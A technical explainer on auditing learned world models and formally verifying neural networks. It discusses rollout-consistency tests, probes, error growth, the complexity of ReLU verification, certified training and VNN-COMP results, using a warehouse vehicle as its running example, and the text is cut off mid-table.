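Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider chose three simulated tasks for their simplicity. In Pendulum, a motor has to swing a pole upright and balance it. In CartPole, the agent has to do the same by pushing the cart that carries the pole. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to bring its fingertip to a target. In each task, three to six numbers describe the whole physical state, and nothing in the motion is random. The researchers trained DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel on each task, both from images and from the true state, using four random seeds per setup, for a total of 72 models.

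TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 earned high rewards from images even though their latent rollouts were poor. After ten steps of CartPole, TD-MPC2 scored 29.6 per cent and DreamerV3 63.8, compared with 97.4 and 95.2 for the same designs trained on the true state. LeWorldModel had the opposite problem, with a score of 96.7 per cent and a reward of only 151. In the example rollouts from images, the pole angle predicted by each of the three models left the true path within 30 steps, or 0.6 seconds. (One passage of the paper gives 0.3 seconds, but its step length of 0.02 seconds makes 0.6 correct.)

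These agents can do well with bad rollouts because neither uses long rollouts to choose its actions, and a fresh image corrects both at every step. Their rollouts are still poor evidence of what will happen, which matters to an operator who relies on them.

TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 learned from their own increasingly skilled play but were tested on predicting the results of random actions, which probably lowered their scores somewhat. This can't be the whole explanation, because the versions trained on the true state were tested on the same random actions and still scored above 95 per cent after ten steps.

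Much of the trouble is with velocity. The probes read positions from the latent states with errors of 0 to 7 per cent in most conditions, and velocities with errors of 3 to 22 per cent, measured against a control probe trained on shuffled answers. When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider supplied the true velocities at the start of each CartPole rollout, TD-MPC2's ten-step score rose from 29.6 to 80.8 per cent. DreamerV3's fell from 63.8 to 37.9 per cent, possibly because of how its recurrent network handled the added velocities.

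In the warehouse, this kind of error would be hard to see in a decoded picture. If the model places a person correctly but predicts that they are standing still when they are walking at 1.5 m/s, the first frame looks right, but the person's position is off by 2.25 m in the last frame.

LeWorldModel can fail even when its input includes velocities. In another experiment, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider replaced the images with the five numbers of the true CartPole state, scrambled by a fixed, exactly reversible function. The input then contained all the information the model needed, but the model failed the task when the scrambling had two or more layers.

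### Perfect probes, falling rewards

An audit that relies on probes and skips the rollouts can fail, and an experiment in the same paper shows why. In the experiment, a planner for CartPole receives the exact physical state and predicts with the true simulator instead of a learned model. The experimenters add random noise to the simulator at 15 strengths, from none to severe.

As the noise increased, both LRC and reward fell. The probes stayed perfect because they read the present state, which the planner received without error. The fault was entirely in the step from one state to the next, which no probe on the present state can detect.

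The experimenters then kept the simulator exact and added the noise to the encoder instead. LRC collapsed, but the reward could stay high. A low LRC therefore suggests that the rollouts are unreliable, but an auditor needs other evidence to judge whether the agent will perform badly.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider describe their results as counterexamples to the idea that successful control implies an accurate model, and their three toy tasks can't support a much stronger claim. The tasks have no chance events or other moving agents, and no object hides another for long. The results don't establish how often a large model of a busy warehouse would fail, or whether it would fail in the same way.

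A high score can also hide errors that matter to the operator. LRC weights each part of the latent state in proportion to how much it varies. If the numbers that represent people account for 1 per cent of the variation, a model can get them completely wrong and still score 99 per cent. The test also uses random actions, which leave out the plans a planner would pick, so it doesn't replace the closed-track test. An auditor should also apply a distance probe to the predicted latent states, to express the result in centimetres to the nearest person.

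### How small errors grow

A model can be nearly right at every step and badly wrong after 50. Let E(k) be the error after k steps, e the new error that each step adds, and L the factor by which a step magnifies the error already present. In the worst case,

E(k + 1) = L · E(k) + e

Starting from no error, this adds up to

E(k) = e · (Lᵏ − 1) / (L − 1)

With L = 1.1, L⁵⁰ is about 117.4, so the error after 50 steps is about 1,164 e. Without magnification (L = 1) it would be 50 e, and with L = 0.9 it would never exceed 10 e.

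Suppose the vehicle's model misplaces a person by 1 mm per step, with L = 1.1. After the 15 steps that the planner uses, the error is about 3 cm, which is harmless. After 50 steps, or five seconds, it is 1.16 m. The error stays below 20 cm only if the model adds less than about 6.3 mm of error per step over 15 steps, or about 0.17 mm per step over 50.

Real errors partly cancel, so they often grow more slowly than this. But engineers can't train L to be as low as they like, because it depends on the world as well as on the network. A pole that leans slightly further falls slightly faster, so even a perfect model of a falling pole has to magnify small errors.

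### Why a general guarantee says so little

The operator would like to turn a prediction error into a limit on how badly the agent's results can differ from what the model promises. A standard result in reinforcement learning, the simulation lemma, does this. It compares the total reward that a fixed policy earns in the world, V, with the total it earns in the model, V̂. Both totals multiply the reward at each later step by another factor of γ, the discount. If every reward lies between 0 and 1 and the model's one-step error is at most ε, then

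|V − V̂| ≤ γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

The error ε is a total-variation distance, the largest difference between any next-step event's probability in the world and its probability under the model. One factor of 1 / (1 − γ) accounts for the number of steps in which the model can err, and the other for how much reward an error can lose.

For a very accurate model with ε = 0.01 and a discount of 0.99, the bound is 0.99 × 0.01 / 0.0001 = 99. The highest possible total is 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100. If the model predicts a total of 50, the bound allows any true total from 0 to 100, so it doesn't narrow the range the operator already knew.

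The bound is loose by a factor of only about two. For example, suppose a vehicle earns 1 at every step and has a one in a hundred chance at each step of breaking down permanently. A model that leaves out breakdowns has a one-step error of exactly 0.01. It predicts a total of 100, while the true total is about 50. A more careful calculation shows that no model with this one-step error can be further off in its predicted total.

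Shorter horizons make the bound much tighter. With a discount of 0.9, it is 0.9 out of a possible 10, which is informative. Total-variation distance is also a strict measure for physical motion. If the world and its model are both deterministic and their next states differ by a millimetre, the distance is 1, its maximum, and the lemma gives no useful limit at any of these discounts.

### Conditions under which a model has to find the true variables

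General bounds are weak partly because they assume little about the world. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) make stronger assumptions in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* and prove a much stronger result. LeJEPA, the training method on which LeWorldModel builds, teaches an encoder to give similar latent states to neighbouring moments. It also keeps the overall distribution of latent states close to a standard Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, so that they can't all collapse to one point.

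The proof assumes a world whose true variables are independent of one another and normally distributed, with each one changing according to

s′ = ρ · s + √(1 − ρ²) · noise

Here ρ, a number between 0 and 1, is the correlation between one moment and the next. The encoder sees only images or other measurements that mix these variables in an unknown, possibly very complicated way. Klindt and colleagues show that training reaches its optimum only if the latent state is the vector of true variables, apart from a rotation or reflection.

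Any feature the encoder might compute from the true variables is a sum of a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on. From one moment to the next, the linear part keeps a correlation of ρ, the quadratic part ρ² and the cubic part ρ³. With ρ = 0.9, these are 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73. Training rewards high correlation, so any nonlinear part makes the encoding score worse, and the best encoding is linear.

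An auditor can then use a linear probe to read every true variable, and in principle a large number of variables doesn't prevent this. In simulations with 2,048 variables, linear read-outs recovered more than 99.9 per cent of the variance. They also worked with 4,096 variables once the researchers increased the number of examples in each training step.

The assumptions are demanding, however. Within the class of worlds the paper considers, the guarantee holds only for the Gaussian distribution. If training falls slightly short of the optimum, the proven error limit rises gradually, but it depends on the shortfall divided by 2ρ(1 − ρ), which is about 50 times the shortfall when ρ = 0.99.

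The researchers also trained encoders on images of the Reacher arm. When they drew the joint angles from the assumed process, recovery reached 0.95 out of 1. On recordings of an agent doing its task with the same arm, the total score never passed 0.5, although a linear read-out still recovered each joint angle with a score of about 0.8 at the best spacing between frames. Operators usually have recordings of a skilled agent, which cover a narrow, uneven part of what can happen. In the warehouse, a vehicle that obeys the speed rule makes its speed depend on its distance to people, so the more closely it follows the rule, the more its recordings violate the assumption that the variables are independent.

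The theorem covers the encoder. Klindt and colleagues also prove that planning in the latent state gives the same plan as planning with the true variables, but they assume that the latent dynamics are correct and that the cost function doesn't change when the variables are rotated. A penalty for speed near a person depends on two particular variables, so it doesn't meet the second assumption unless engineers first work out the rotation.

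Liu, Huang and Shi (2026), in *I Act Therefore I Am*, extend the theory to models that take actions as input. Their theorem shows that each variable can be recovered separately, and it doesn't require Gaussian variables. It has two conditions: the observation must determine the state completely, and different actions must change how each variable evolves in sufficiently different ways. For d variables, the second condition requires 2d + 1 suitable actions. A camera that can't see behind a rack breaks the first condition. The second fails in the warehouse when a person hasn't noticed the vehicle, because that person walks the same way whatever the vehicle does. The theorem then doesn't cover that person's position, though a model may learn it anyway.

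### A small model trained on long rollouts

The group behind LRC has also built a model that scores well on it. *world2vec* (Schmidt, Gonzalez Laiz and colleagues, 2026) makes two main changes to the usual method. The dynamics network predicts how fast the latent state is changing, and the program adds that change to the current state. The model also trains on rollouts of 10 to 40 steps, so errors that build up over many steps count during training. It learns from images and random actions, without rewards. One version keeps its latent states apart with LeJEPA's Gaussian rule, and the other compares them with randomly chosen examples.

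The table averages the two measures of rollout quality over Pendulum, Reacher and CartPole, and gives the reward on each task out of 1,000. In the retrieval test, the program has to pick the true future out of more than 500 candidates by how close each one is to the prediction.

| Model | Parameters | LRC after 1 s | Retrieval | Pendulum | Reacher | CartPole |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 17 million | 52.3% | 52.7% | 668 | 792 | 899 |
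| TD-MPC2 | 5 million | 15.5% | 12.1% | 911 | 744 | 894 |
| LeWorldModel | 18 million | 0.0% | 1.7% | 5 | 69 | 171 |
| One-step baseline, Gaussian | 0.3 million | 37.4% | 20.3% | 12 | 87 | 201 |
| world2vec, Gaussian | 0.3 million | 96.1% | 67.9% | 434 | 570 | 221 |
| world2vec, comparison | 0.3 million | 97.7% | 70.7% | 826 | 895 | 232 |

This is a strong result for a model with 17 to 60 times fewer parameters than the agents it was compared with. It also shows that a model can learn from images without producing poor rollouts. The comparison favours world2vec a little, because it was tuned on the retrieval measure while the larger agents ran mostly with their default settings.

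CartPole is the exception an auditor should look at. The comparison version of world2vec has an LRC of 97.7 per cent there, yet it finds the right future only 39 per cent of the time and fails the task. In the rollout-length experiments, the Gaussian version predicted its own latent states well on CartPole, with an LRC of 89 per cent, but those states left out much of the world. A probe could recover only 39 per cent of the variance in the physical state.

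Schmidt and colleagues also tried a version whose dynamics are a short list of polynomial terms instead of a network. For one of 71 simulated chaotic systems, they print the equations it recovered, which a person can compare with the true ones. Few other methods let an auditor read a model's dynamics so directly, though the simulated systems involve no images or actions.

### Planets without gravity

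In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) studied a much larger model, a transformer with 109 million parameters. They trained it on 10 million simulated solar systems, about 20 billion tokens of planet positions. On new solar systems, its predictions of the next position explained more than 99.99 per cent of the variance.

To test whether the model had learned anything like Newton's mechanics, they then trained it further, on a small number of examples, to output the gravitational force on each planet. A model that already worked with masses and distances should learn this easily, since the force is a simple function of them. The predicted forces were inaccurate. When a program searched for a formula that matched them, it found a different one for each sample of solar systems. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), where m₁ is a mass. The same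 search recovered Newton's law from the predictions of a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

This result is limited evidence because the simulation left out the planets' pull on each other. Every orbit was therefore a simple ellipse, which a model can continue without representing force. Further training is also an indirect way to find out what a network represents. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up, begins by noting that the reason for the failure remained unclear.

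An experiment with the board game Othello suggests a possible explanation. Vafa and colleagues trained a network to predict moves, then trained it further to output the board. Many of its boards were wrong, but they often allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real ones. The network had kept the distinctions its training task required and lost others. A warehouse model could likewise fail to distinguish a person standing still from a person about to turn around, if the difference rarely mattered in its recordings.

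### Accuracy, size and faithfulness

These studies do not support the idea that a larger or more accurate model is automatically more faithful. The clearest evidence on size is the baseline in the world2vec table. It has the same number of parameters as world2vec and the same kind of training data, but its LRC is 37.4 per cent, compared with 96.1 per cent for world2vec. The difference comes from how the dynamics network works and how long the training rollouts are. Training data matter as much. On Reacher, LeWorldModel scored 0 per cent after training on its original data and 95.2 per cent after training on the data of Schmidt and colleagues, who tested both versions on their own recordings. However, the second version reached its goals only 14.7 per cent of the time, compared with 81.6 per cent for the first.

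None of this shows that size is harmful. A model of a warehouse full of people surely needs more parameters than a model of a pole on a cart, and no experiment here enlarged one model step by step while everything else stayed the same. The closest test widened the latent state in the Gaussian version of world2vec from 32 to 128 numbers, which lowered the average retrieval score from 70 to 42 per cent.

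Accuracy is harder to separate from faithfulness, because a model that predicted everything correctly, for any actions and any number of steps, would follow the world by definition. But a model can be accurate without being faithful if its accuracy is measured only one step ahead, only on familiar data, or only in its own latent state. An operator told that a 200-million-parameter model is 99 per cent accurate should ask whether the builder measured accuracy in one of these limited ways.

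World2vec's dynamics network has only about 42,000 parameters, and so far it has controlled a pendulum and a two-jointed arm. If a network that small could predict what happens in a warehouse, the operator would have far less to check.

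## Why proofs become harder as networks grow

A computer can test a dynamics network with 42,000 parameters faster than one with 200 million, but proving something about the smaller network isn't necessarily easier. The difficulty of a proof depends only loosely on the number of parameters. It depends more on how many different ways the network can respond to the inputs in question, and on how closely a program can estimate those responses without trying every input.

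### What a proof has to cover

Formal verification of a network f means proving that f(x) meets a stated condition for every input x in a stated set X. For robustness around one camera image, X is the set of images close to it, and the condition is that the network commands at most 0.5 m/s. Verifiers, the programs that attempt such proofs, usually search for a violation. If a verifier finds an image in X for which the network commands 0.6 m/s, the property is false and the engineer has an example to study. If it shows that no image in X breaks the limit, it has proved the property.

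A verifier can't check the images one by one, so it has to check many of them together. This is easy for a linear function, which multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Linear programming can find the largest value of such a function over a whole set of images, often within seconds, even when each image has thousands of pixels.

Networks are not linear, because each unit passes its weighted sum through an activation function. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, worked with a very common one, the rectified linear unit or ReLU:

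ReLU(x) = max(0, x)

When a ReLU unit's sum is positive, the unit is active and returns the sum unchanged. Otherwise it is inactive and returns 0. Once a verifier has fixed the state of every unit, the network is linear and can be checked with linear programming. But n units have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states. The networks that Katz and colleagues checked, prototypes for avoiding collisions between aircraft, had 300 ReLU units each, so each network had up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 91 digits.

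Most of those combinations usually don't matter. If the sum that enters a unit lies between 0.2 and 3 for every input in X, the unit is always active and needs no separate cases. A unit is undecided only if its sum is positive for some inputs in X and negative for others, and each undecided unit can double the number of cases. Ten undecided units give at most 1,024 cases, which a laptop can handle, but 40 can give about 1.1 trillion.

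### Bounds and splits

A verifier uses bound propagation to find out which units are undecided. It starts with the lowest and highest value of each input and calculates a range for every unit, layer by layer. In the simplest version, interval bound propagation, the upper bound of a weighted sum uses the highest value of each input with a positive weight and the lowest value of each input with a negative weight. This takes little more computation than running the network twice.

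Interval bounds are always valid, but they can be too wide. Take a network with two ReLU units,

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), for x between −1 and 1

Each unit returns a value between 0 and 1, so the interval bounds for y are 0 and 2. But y is the absolute value of x, which lies between 0 and 1. The interval calculation reached 2 by using x = 1 for the first unit and x = −1 for the second, which can't both be true. A verifier using these bounds couldn't prove that y never exceeds 1.5, although this is true.

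Splitting the range at zero makes the bounds exact. For x between 0 and 1, the first unit returns x and the second returns 0, so the bounds for y are 0 and 1. In the other half, the units swap roles and the bounds are the same, so they hold for every x in the range. Two undecided units could produce four cases, but this single split decides both units and leaves only two, because the other two combinations can occur only at x = 0.

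Branch and bound repeats this procedure on large networks. The verifier calculates bounds for a piece of X and discards the piece if the bounds prove the property there. Otherwise, it looks for a violation, and if it finds none, it splits the piece in two and calculates bounds for each half. It can split the range of an input, as above, or split on the state of a unit. For a ReLU network, splitting on unit states always leads to an answer given enough time and memory. In practice, the verifier stops at a time limit and reports "unknown", which isn't evidence for or against the property.

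Tighter bounds make fewer splits necessary. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, describe a widely used method called CROWN, which encloses each undecided ReLU between two sloping lines. If the unit's sum lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the upper line is

ReLU(x) ≤ u · (x − l) / (u − l)

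In the example, this gives upper bounds of (x + 1)/2 for the first unit and (1 − x)/2 for the second. When the verifier adds them, x cancels and the bound is exactly 1, without any split. Sloping lines can also give loose bounds. For y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) on the same range, the best such lines give an upper bound of 0.75, while the true maximum is 0.5.

Interval bounds also get worse with depth, even in a network without ReLUs. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give the example of a layer that turns two numbers, each between −1 and 1, into their sum and their difference. A second layer of the same kind returns twice the original numbers, so the true range is −2 to 2. The interval bounds are −4 to 4 because they treat the sum and the difference as unrelated. After 15 such layers, one for each step of the vehicle's rollout, the true range is −256 to 256 and the interval bounds are −32,768 to 32,768,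 which is 128 times too wide.

### Hard problems and hard networks

Katz and colleagues also claimed that checking ReLU networks is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a computer can quickly confirm a correct "yes" answer when given the right evidence. Here the question is whether a violation exists, and the evidence is an input that produces one. An NP-complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in NP. All known methods for such problems take exponential time on the worst inputs, and most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists, although nobody has proved this.

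In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) found and repaired gaps in the original proof. They also showed that the problem remains NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and for networks whose weights and offsets take only three values (one negative, one zero and one positive).

NP-completeness also makes a violation easier to confirm than the absence of one. Anyone can confirm a violation by running the network once on the input that causes it. A proof that none exists may have to cover every case in the search, so an operator who is told "proved" has to trust the verifier or check a very long record of its work.

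Some types of model are harder to check than others. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares decision diagrams, perceptrons and multilayer networks on four questions about a single decision. All the models have on-off inputs and a yes-or-no output. A decision diagram is a flow chart of questions about the inputs in which no question appears twice on the same path. Decision trees are a special case. A perceptron compares one weighted sum with a threshold, and a multilayer network is an ordinary ReLU network. "Fast" means the time needed to answer a question grows polynomially with the size of the model.

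| Question | Decision diagram | Perceptron | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k inputs change the output? | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
| Do some k inputs settle the output, whatever the others are? | NP-complete | Fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Do these particular inputs settle the output? | Fast | Fast | coNP-complete |
| With some inputs fixed, how many settings of the others give "yes"? | Fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

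The class coNP is like NP, except that a computer can quickly confirm a "no" answer rather than a "yes". Σ₂ᵖ contains questions of the form "is there a choice that works in every case?", and most researchers believe these are harder than NP problems. #P problems ask for the number of solutions, and researchers generally believe these are harder still.

The multilayer network does worst on the first three questions and ties with the perceptron on the last. But the simpler models have hard questions too, so an auditor who recommends a decision tree because it is "interpretable" should say which question it will make easier. Replacing the network with an equivalent diagram does not solve the problem in general either. A program that could quickly convert every network into a diagram could also quickly answer the first question for every network, which is impossible if NP-complete problems have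 no fast solution.

All these results describe the worst case within a class of networks, which Barceló and colleagues list as a limitation of their work. A class is hard if some of its members are hard, and a particular trained network may not be one of them. For example, a network with 200 million parameters always produces the same output if the weights in its last layer are all zero, and the proof takes one line. Katz and colleagues found that the search could ignore many of the units in the aircraft networks.

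So no verifier is likely to be fast on every network, and a builder can't promise before trying when a proof will be finished. But NP-completeness isn't a reason not to try. A successful proof also doesn't guarantee another after the vehicle's network is retrained, since the new network may have more undecided units.

### What a world model adds

A policy network runs once for each decision, while the vehicle's planner runs its dynamics network 7,500 times. To prove something about the planner's choice, a verifier has to treat all these runs as parts of one large network. The copies share the same parameters, but the verifier has to account for each copy's units separately, because a unit can be active at one step of a rollout and inactive at the next. Even a dynamics network with only 100 ReLU units would contribute 1,500 units to a single rollout and 750,000 to a decision. The encoder and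 the reward and value predictors add more.

Chaining also makes the network deeper. If the dynamics network has four layers, a rollout of 15 steps has 60, and bounds can widen at each of them. Prediction errors partly cancel in practice, but a proof can use this cancellation only if its bounds track which values vary together. Many world models also use smooth activation functions instead of ReLUs. These functions can't be divided into a few linear pieces, so a verifier has to bound each curve from above and below, and split its input range wherever the bounds are too wide.

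The camera adds 49,152 input numbers. A proof about a policy network that reads the same camera must also account for them, so this difficulty comes from the sensor rather than from planning. A proof that starts from the latent state avoids it but covers only the part of the agent after the encoder.

A planner's choice is also a different kind of object from a policy network's output. For a policy network, the operator's rule takes the form

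for every situation, the network's action obeys the rule

For a planner it becomes

for every situation and every plan, either a better plan exists or the plan obeys the rule

where "better" means that the planner gives it a higher score. A verifier can't clear a plan that breaks the rule by looking at that plan alone. It has to show that some other plan beats it in every situation where it would break the rule.

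If the planner chooses from a fixed list of 500 plans, "a better plan exists" means that at least one of the other 499 scores higher than the bad plan. A violation is then a single image for which a bad plan scores higher than all the others, and an engineer can confirm it by running the planner. If the planner must find the best of infinitely many plans, confirming a violation means showing that none of them scores higher than the bad plan, which can be a hard search in itself. Such a violation has the same structure as the second question in the table, since it requires a situation and a bad plan that no other plan beats.

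This describes the logical form of the task and is not a proved lower bound on its difficulty. A planner can have structure that makes the proof easy. For example, if it discards every plan whose first speed is above 0.5 m/s, its commands obey the limit in every situation, and the verifier doesn't have to examine the scores.

The nearest proved result, in Simas's *Less Is Harder Than More* (2026), concerns the simpler question of whether a sensor can be removed from a system without changing its set of best actions in any situation. Answering this is coNP-complete when a compact logic circuit calculates the scores, even with only two actions. The theorem covers on-off circuits, so it doesn't settle anything about the warehouse. Simas also shows how much the answer depends on which inputs a claim covers. A digit classifier that reads 16 image blocks needed only 11 to give the same answers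 on 510 held-out inputs, but 15 to do so on all of the roughly 4.3 billion possible inputs. Simas could check all of these without running each one because the classifier was a decision tree, so its branches could be compared directly.

Comparing two scores also requires tighter bounds than checking one score against a limit. If a verifier can bound each score only to within 0.1, it can't determine which plan scores higher unless the scores differ by more than 0.2. In a set of 500 normally distributed scores, the best beats the second best by only about 0.3 standard deviations on average. The verifier only has to show that the top-scoring plan obeys the rule, not identify that plan, but safe and unsafe plans will often score this close together.

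The strict property may also be false, because in a rare random draw all 500 plans can start too fast. If it is false, no amount of computing can prove it, but the builder can fix the planner by always including a plan that brakes.

### Which kind of size matters

Rollouts already show that a proof can become harder while the number of parameters stays the same. Complexity theory separates the different kinds of size more precisely. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, consider a simple method that lists every region of the input space in which a ReLU network is linear and checks each one. Its running time is about

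n^((ℓ − 1) · d) · poly(N)

Here n is the number of hidden units, ℓ the number of layers, d the number of inputs, and N the length of the network's description, including all its parameters. poly(N) is a polynomial in N. Depth and input dimension appear in the exponent, while the number of parameters enters directly only through N.

With 100 hidden units, three layers and two inputs, the first factor is 100⁴, or 100 million. Using four inputs instead of two, or five layers instead of three, raises it to 10¹⁶. Doubling the units in the original network multiplies the factor by only 16, although this can nearly quadruple the number of parameters. Froese and colleagues prove that no method can do much better in the worst case, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard but unproven conjecture. They also show that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with a single input if the depth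 can grow without limit. A short latent state therefore doesn't make long rollouts easy to verify in the worst case.

For the vehicle's camera, the exponent would be at least 49,152, so nobody would use this method. Real camera images vary in far fewer ways than that, but a proof can use this fact only if someone defines which images are realistic, and that usually takes a second network. Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024), in *Hard to Explain*, prove that for a broad family of questions about a model's decision, the second model can determine how hard the question is to answer. Their example is a decision tree that distinguishes images of 0 from images of 1. A computer can quickly find a small set of pixels that fixes the tree's answer whatever values the other pixels take. If the other pixels have to form a realistic image, as judged by a neural network, the task becomes NP-hard. Restricting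 the question to realistic images makes it more relevant, but the verifier then has to reason about two models.

The choice of X also determines how many units are undecided. In the example with two ReLU units, both are decided if x lies between 0.5 and 1, so no splits are needed on that range. This is why robustness around one photograph is usually easier to prove than a rule for every scene. Sälzer and Lange also prove that if the number of ReLU units is bounded, verification time grows only polynomially with the number of inputs and weights.

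Measurements of memory use show a similar pattern. Vorobyov and Ilyushin ran ten rounds of branch and bound on a digit classifier with six layers of 256 units, whose parameters take up about 1.5 megabytes. The verifier needed 212 megabytes of memory when it handled 512 cases at a time, and 1,537 megabytes when it handled 4,096. Nearly all of this memory stored the slopes of the lower lines, which the verifier adjusts separately for each unit in each case.

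Another experiment replaced some of the sloping-line bounds with interval bounds inside networks of the same width. This moved the lower bound on the output by up to 5.6 in networks with four layers and by up to 792 in networks with six. Deeper networks also have more parameters, so the experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of depth. But the two extra layers increase the parameter count by much less than a factor of two, while the largest shift grew about 140-fold.

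Parameter count is still somewhat useful as a warning, because builders usually add parameters by adding units and layers. An auditor learns more by counting the units that are undecided on the set the proof has to cover and the copies of the network that one decision uses.

### When more parameters help

More parameters may even make a proof easier, by making the network smoother. The usual measure of smoothness is the Lipschitz constant L, the most that the output can change per unit change in the input. Suppose a policy network commands 0.3 m/s for some image and the limit is 0.5 m/s. The command then stays within the limit for every image less than 0.2/L away from that one. This proof needs no splits, and it covers more images when L is smaller.

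Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove that small networks can't be smooth if they fit noisy data too closely. If a model with p parameters fits n examples in d dimensions better than the noise in the labels should allow, then, leaving out logarithmic factors and factors that depend on the noise and the fit,

L ≥ √(n · d / p)

Keeping L constant therefore requires about n · d parameters, and making the model four times larger halves the minimum L. The proof covers models with parameters of limited size and data from distributions such as a Gaussian or a mixture of Gaussians. Distillation, which trains a small network to imitate a large one, barely helps, because the small network is subject to nearly the same limit as if it had learned from the data directly.

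Bubeck and Sellke suggest that this could explain the lack of robust classifiers for ImageNet, a collection of 14 million photographs. They estimate that such a classifier needs 10 to 100 billion parameters, while researchers had trained networks for this purpose with 0.1 to 1 billion. They call the comparison highly speculative, and it depends heavily on how many dimensions the photographs effectively have. With 40 dimensions, an estimate they also mention, the formula gives only 560 million parameters. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the assumption about the data and obtains a weaker limit, √(n/p), so for some data about as many parameters as examples may be enough.

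For the vehicle, the result is a reason not to shrink the network just to make it easier to verify. It doesn't show that a large network is smooth, because the theorem only rules out smooth small ones. L is also hard to establish. Froese and colleagues note that even approximating it to within any constant factor is NP-hard for three-layer ReLU networks. L is defined here using straight-line distance, and changing all 49,152 colour values by 2 moves an image about 443 units. L would therefore have to be below about 0.00045 for the margin of 0.2 m/s to cover every image whose colour values are within 2 units of the original's.

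### Training a network to be verifiable

Engineers can also make verification easier through training. In adversarial training, a program searches for a small change to each training image that causes a mistake, and the network learns from the changed image. These networks resist such attacks well in tests, but verifiers usually can't prove that they do. In certified training, the program uses interval bound propagation to calculate a bound on how bad the output could be, and training reduces that bound so that it becomes tight enough for a proof.

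The search finds a mistake that may not be the worst one, so it underestimates the worst possible loss, and the interval bounds overestimate it. Recent methods combine the two, for example as

training loss = (1 − α) · loss under attack + α · loss from interval bounds

where α is between 0 and 1. A higher α puts more weight on provability. Surprisingly, interval bounds work better here than tighter ones. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, attributes this to their being smoother and more continuous, which makes them easier to optimise.

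De Palma first trains a teacher network to resist attacks, then trains a student to imitate the teacher's internal features while keeping its own bounds tight. The verifier can prove robustness for many more images with the student than with the teacher. Both networks have the same architecture, so they have the same number of parameters, layers and inputs. The student is easier to verify entirely because its parameters have different values, which is the clearest evidence here against treating the number of parameters as the cause of the difficulty.

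In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) have the student imitate the teacher's outputs instead of its features. In a like-for-like comparison with imitating features, this raised the share of images with both a correct answer and a proof by up to 5.4 percentage points.

Making a network verifiable lowers its ordinary accuracy. De Palma writes that verifiability still comes at a "significant cost in standard performance", and that even the best certified networks remain far from ideal on unchanged images. His method and that of Melis and colleagues reduce this loss but don't remove it.

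Both papers train image classifiers to withstand small changes to a single image. To do the same for the warehouse vehicle, a builder would have to keep the bounds tight through the encoder, 15 copies of the dynamics network, and then the comparison of 500 scores. If this training also reduced accuracy, the vehicle would probably get worse at predicting where people will walk. The operator might then have a proof that the planner follows the rule for the people in its predictions, even though those predictions match real people less closely than before.

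## What formal verification tools prove today

Research groups compare their verifiers every year on a shared set of problems, and the results are the best public record of what such tools can prove. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the latest round, which had 13 tools and 3,618 problems on 553 networks. The organisers ran all the tools on rented computers of equal cost. No problem involved a complete model-based agent, but a few came close enough to give the warehouse operator an idea of what to expect.

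### One verification job

Each job in the competition consists of a network file, a property file and a time limit. One set of 186 jobs uses ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues checked in 2017. Each network has five inputs, which describe the state of the aircraft, and five outputs, one for each piece of advice the system can give. The system gives the advice with the lowest output.

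The property file contains a range for every input and a condition on the outputs that would violate the property. For the warehouse vehicle, it might let every colour value vary by 2 units around a recorded image and specify a commanded speed above 0.5 m/s as the violation. A result of "unsat" means that no input in the range produces a violation, so the property is proved. "Sat" means that some input does, and the tool has to supply it as a counterexample. Otherwise, the tool returns "unknown" or reaches its time limit.

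The ACAS Xu jobs took between seconds and days when researchers first ran them, and some never finished. In 2026 the limit was 116 seconds per job, and three tools settled all 186, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. On the first job in the list, three of the 13 tools gave no answer, and the others took between one and 98 seconds.

A new version of the property language, released in 2026, can express properties that use the same network more than once. With the old version, an engineer first had to join the copies into one large network file. The change makes it easier to write properties for planners such as the vehicle's, which uses the same dynamics network 7,500 times per decision, but it doesn't make those properties easier to verify.

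### How much the tools solve

The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 jobs in the main track, or 94 per cent, proving 1,982 properties and refuting 1,182. Almost a third of the jobs concern small sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters, and α,β-CROWN settled all of these jobs, which raises the average a little. The table gives its results for seven sets of jobs.

| Set of jobs | Parameters | Inputs | Property | Proved | Refuted | Solved |
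|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU | 275 | 6 | A controller steers a simulated drone towards its target from every state in a region | 68 | 12 | 100% |
| cersyve | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | Every state marked safe obeys the rules and leads to another safe state | 6 | 6 | 100% |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | The advice meets a condition for whole ranges of aircraft states | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | The label of one image survives a change of 1 unit in 255 to every colour value | 123 | 0 | 61.5% |
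| TLL | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | The output stays on one side of a number over a whole square of inputs | 20 | 12 | 100% |
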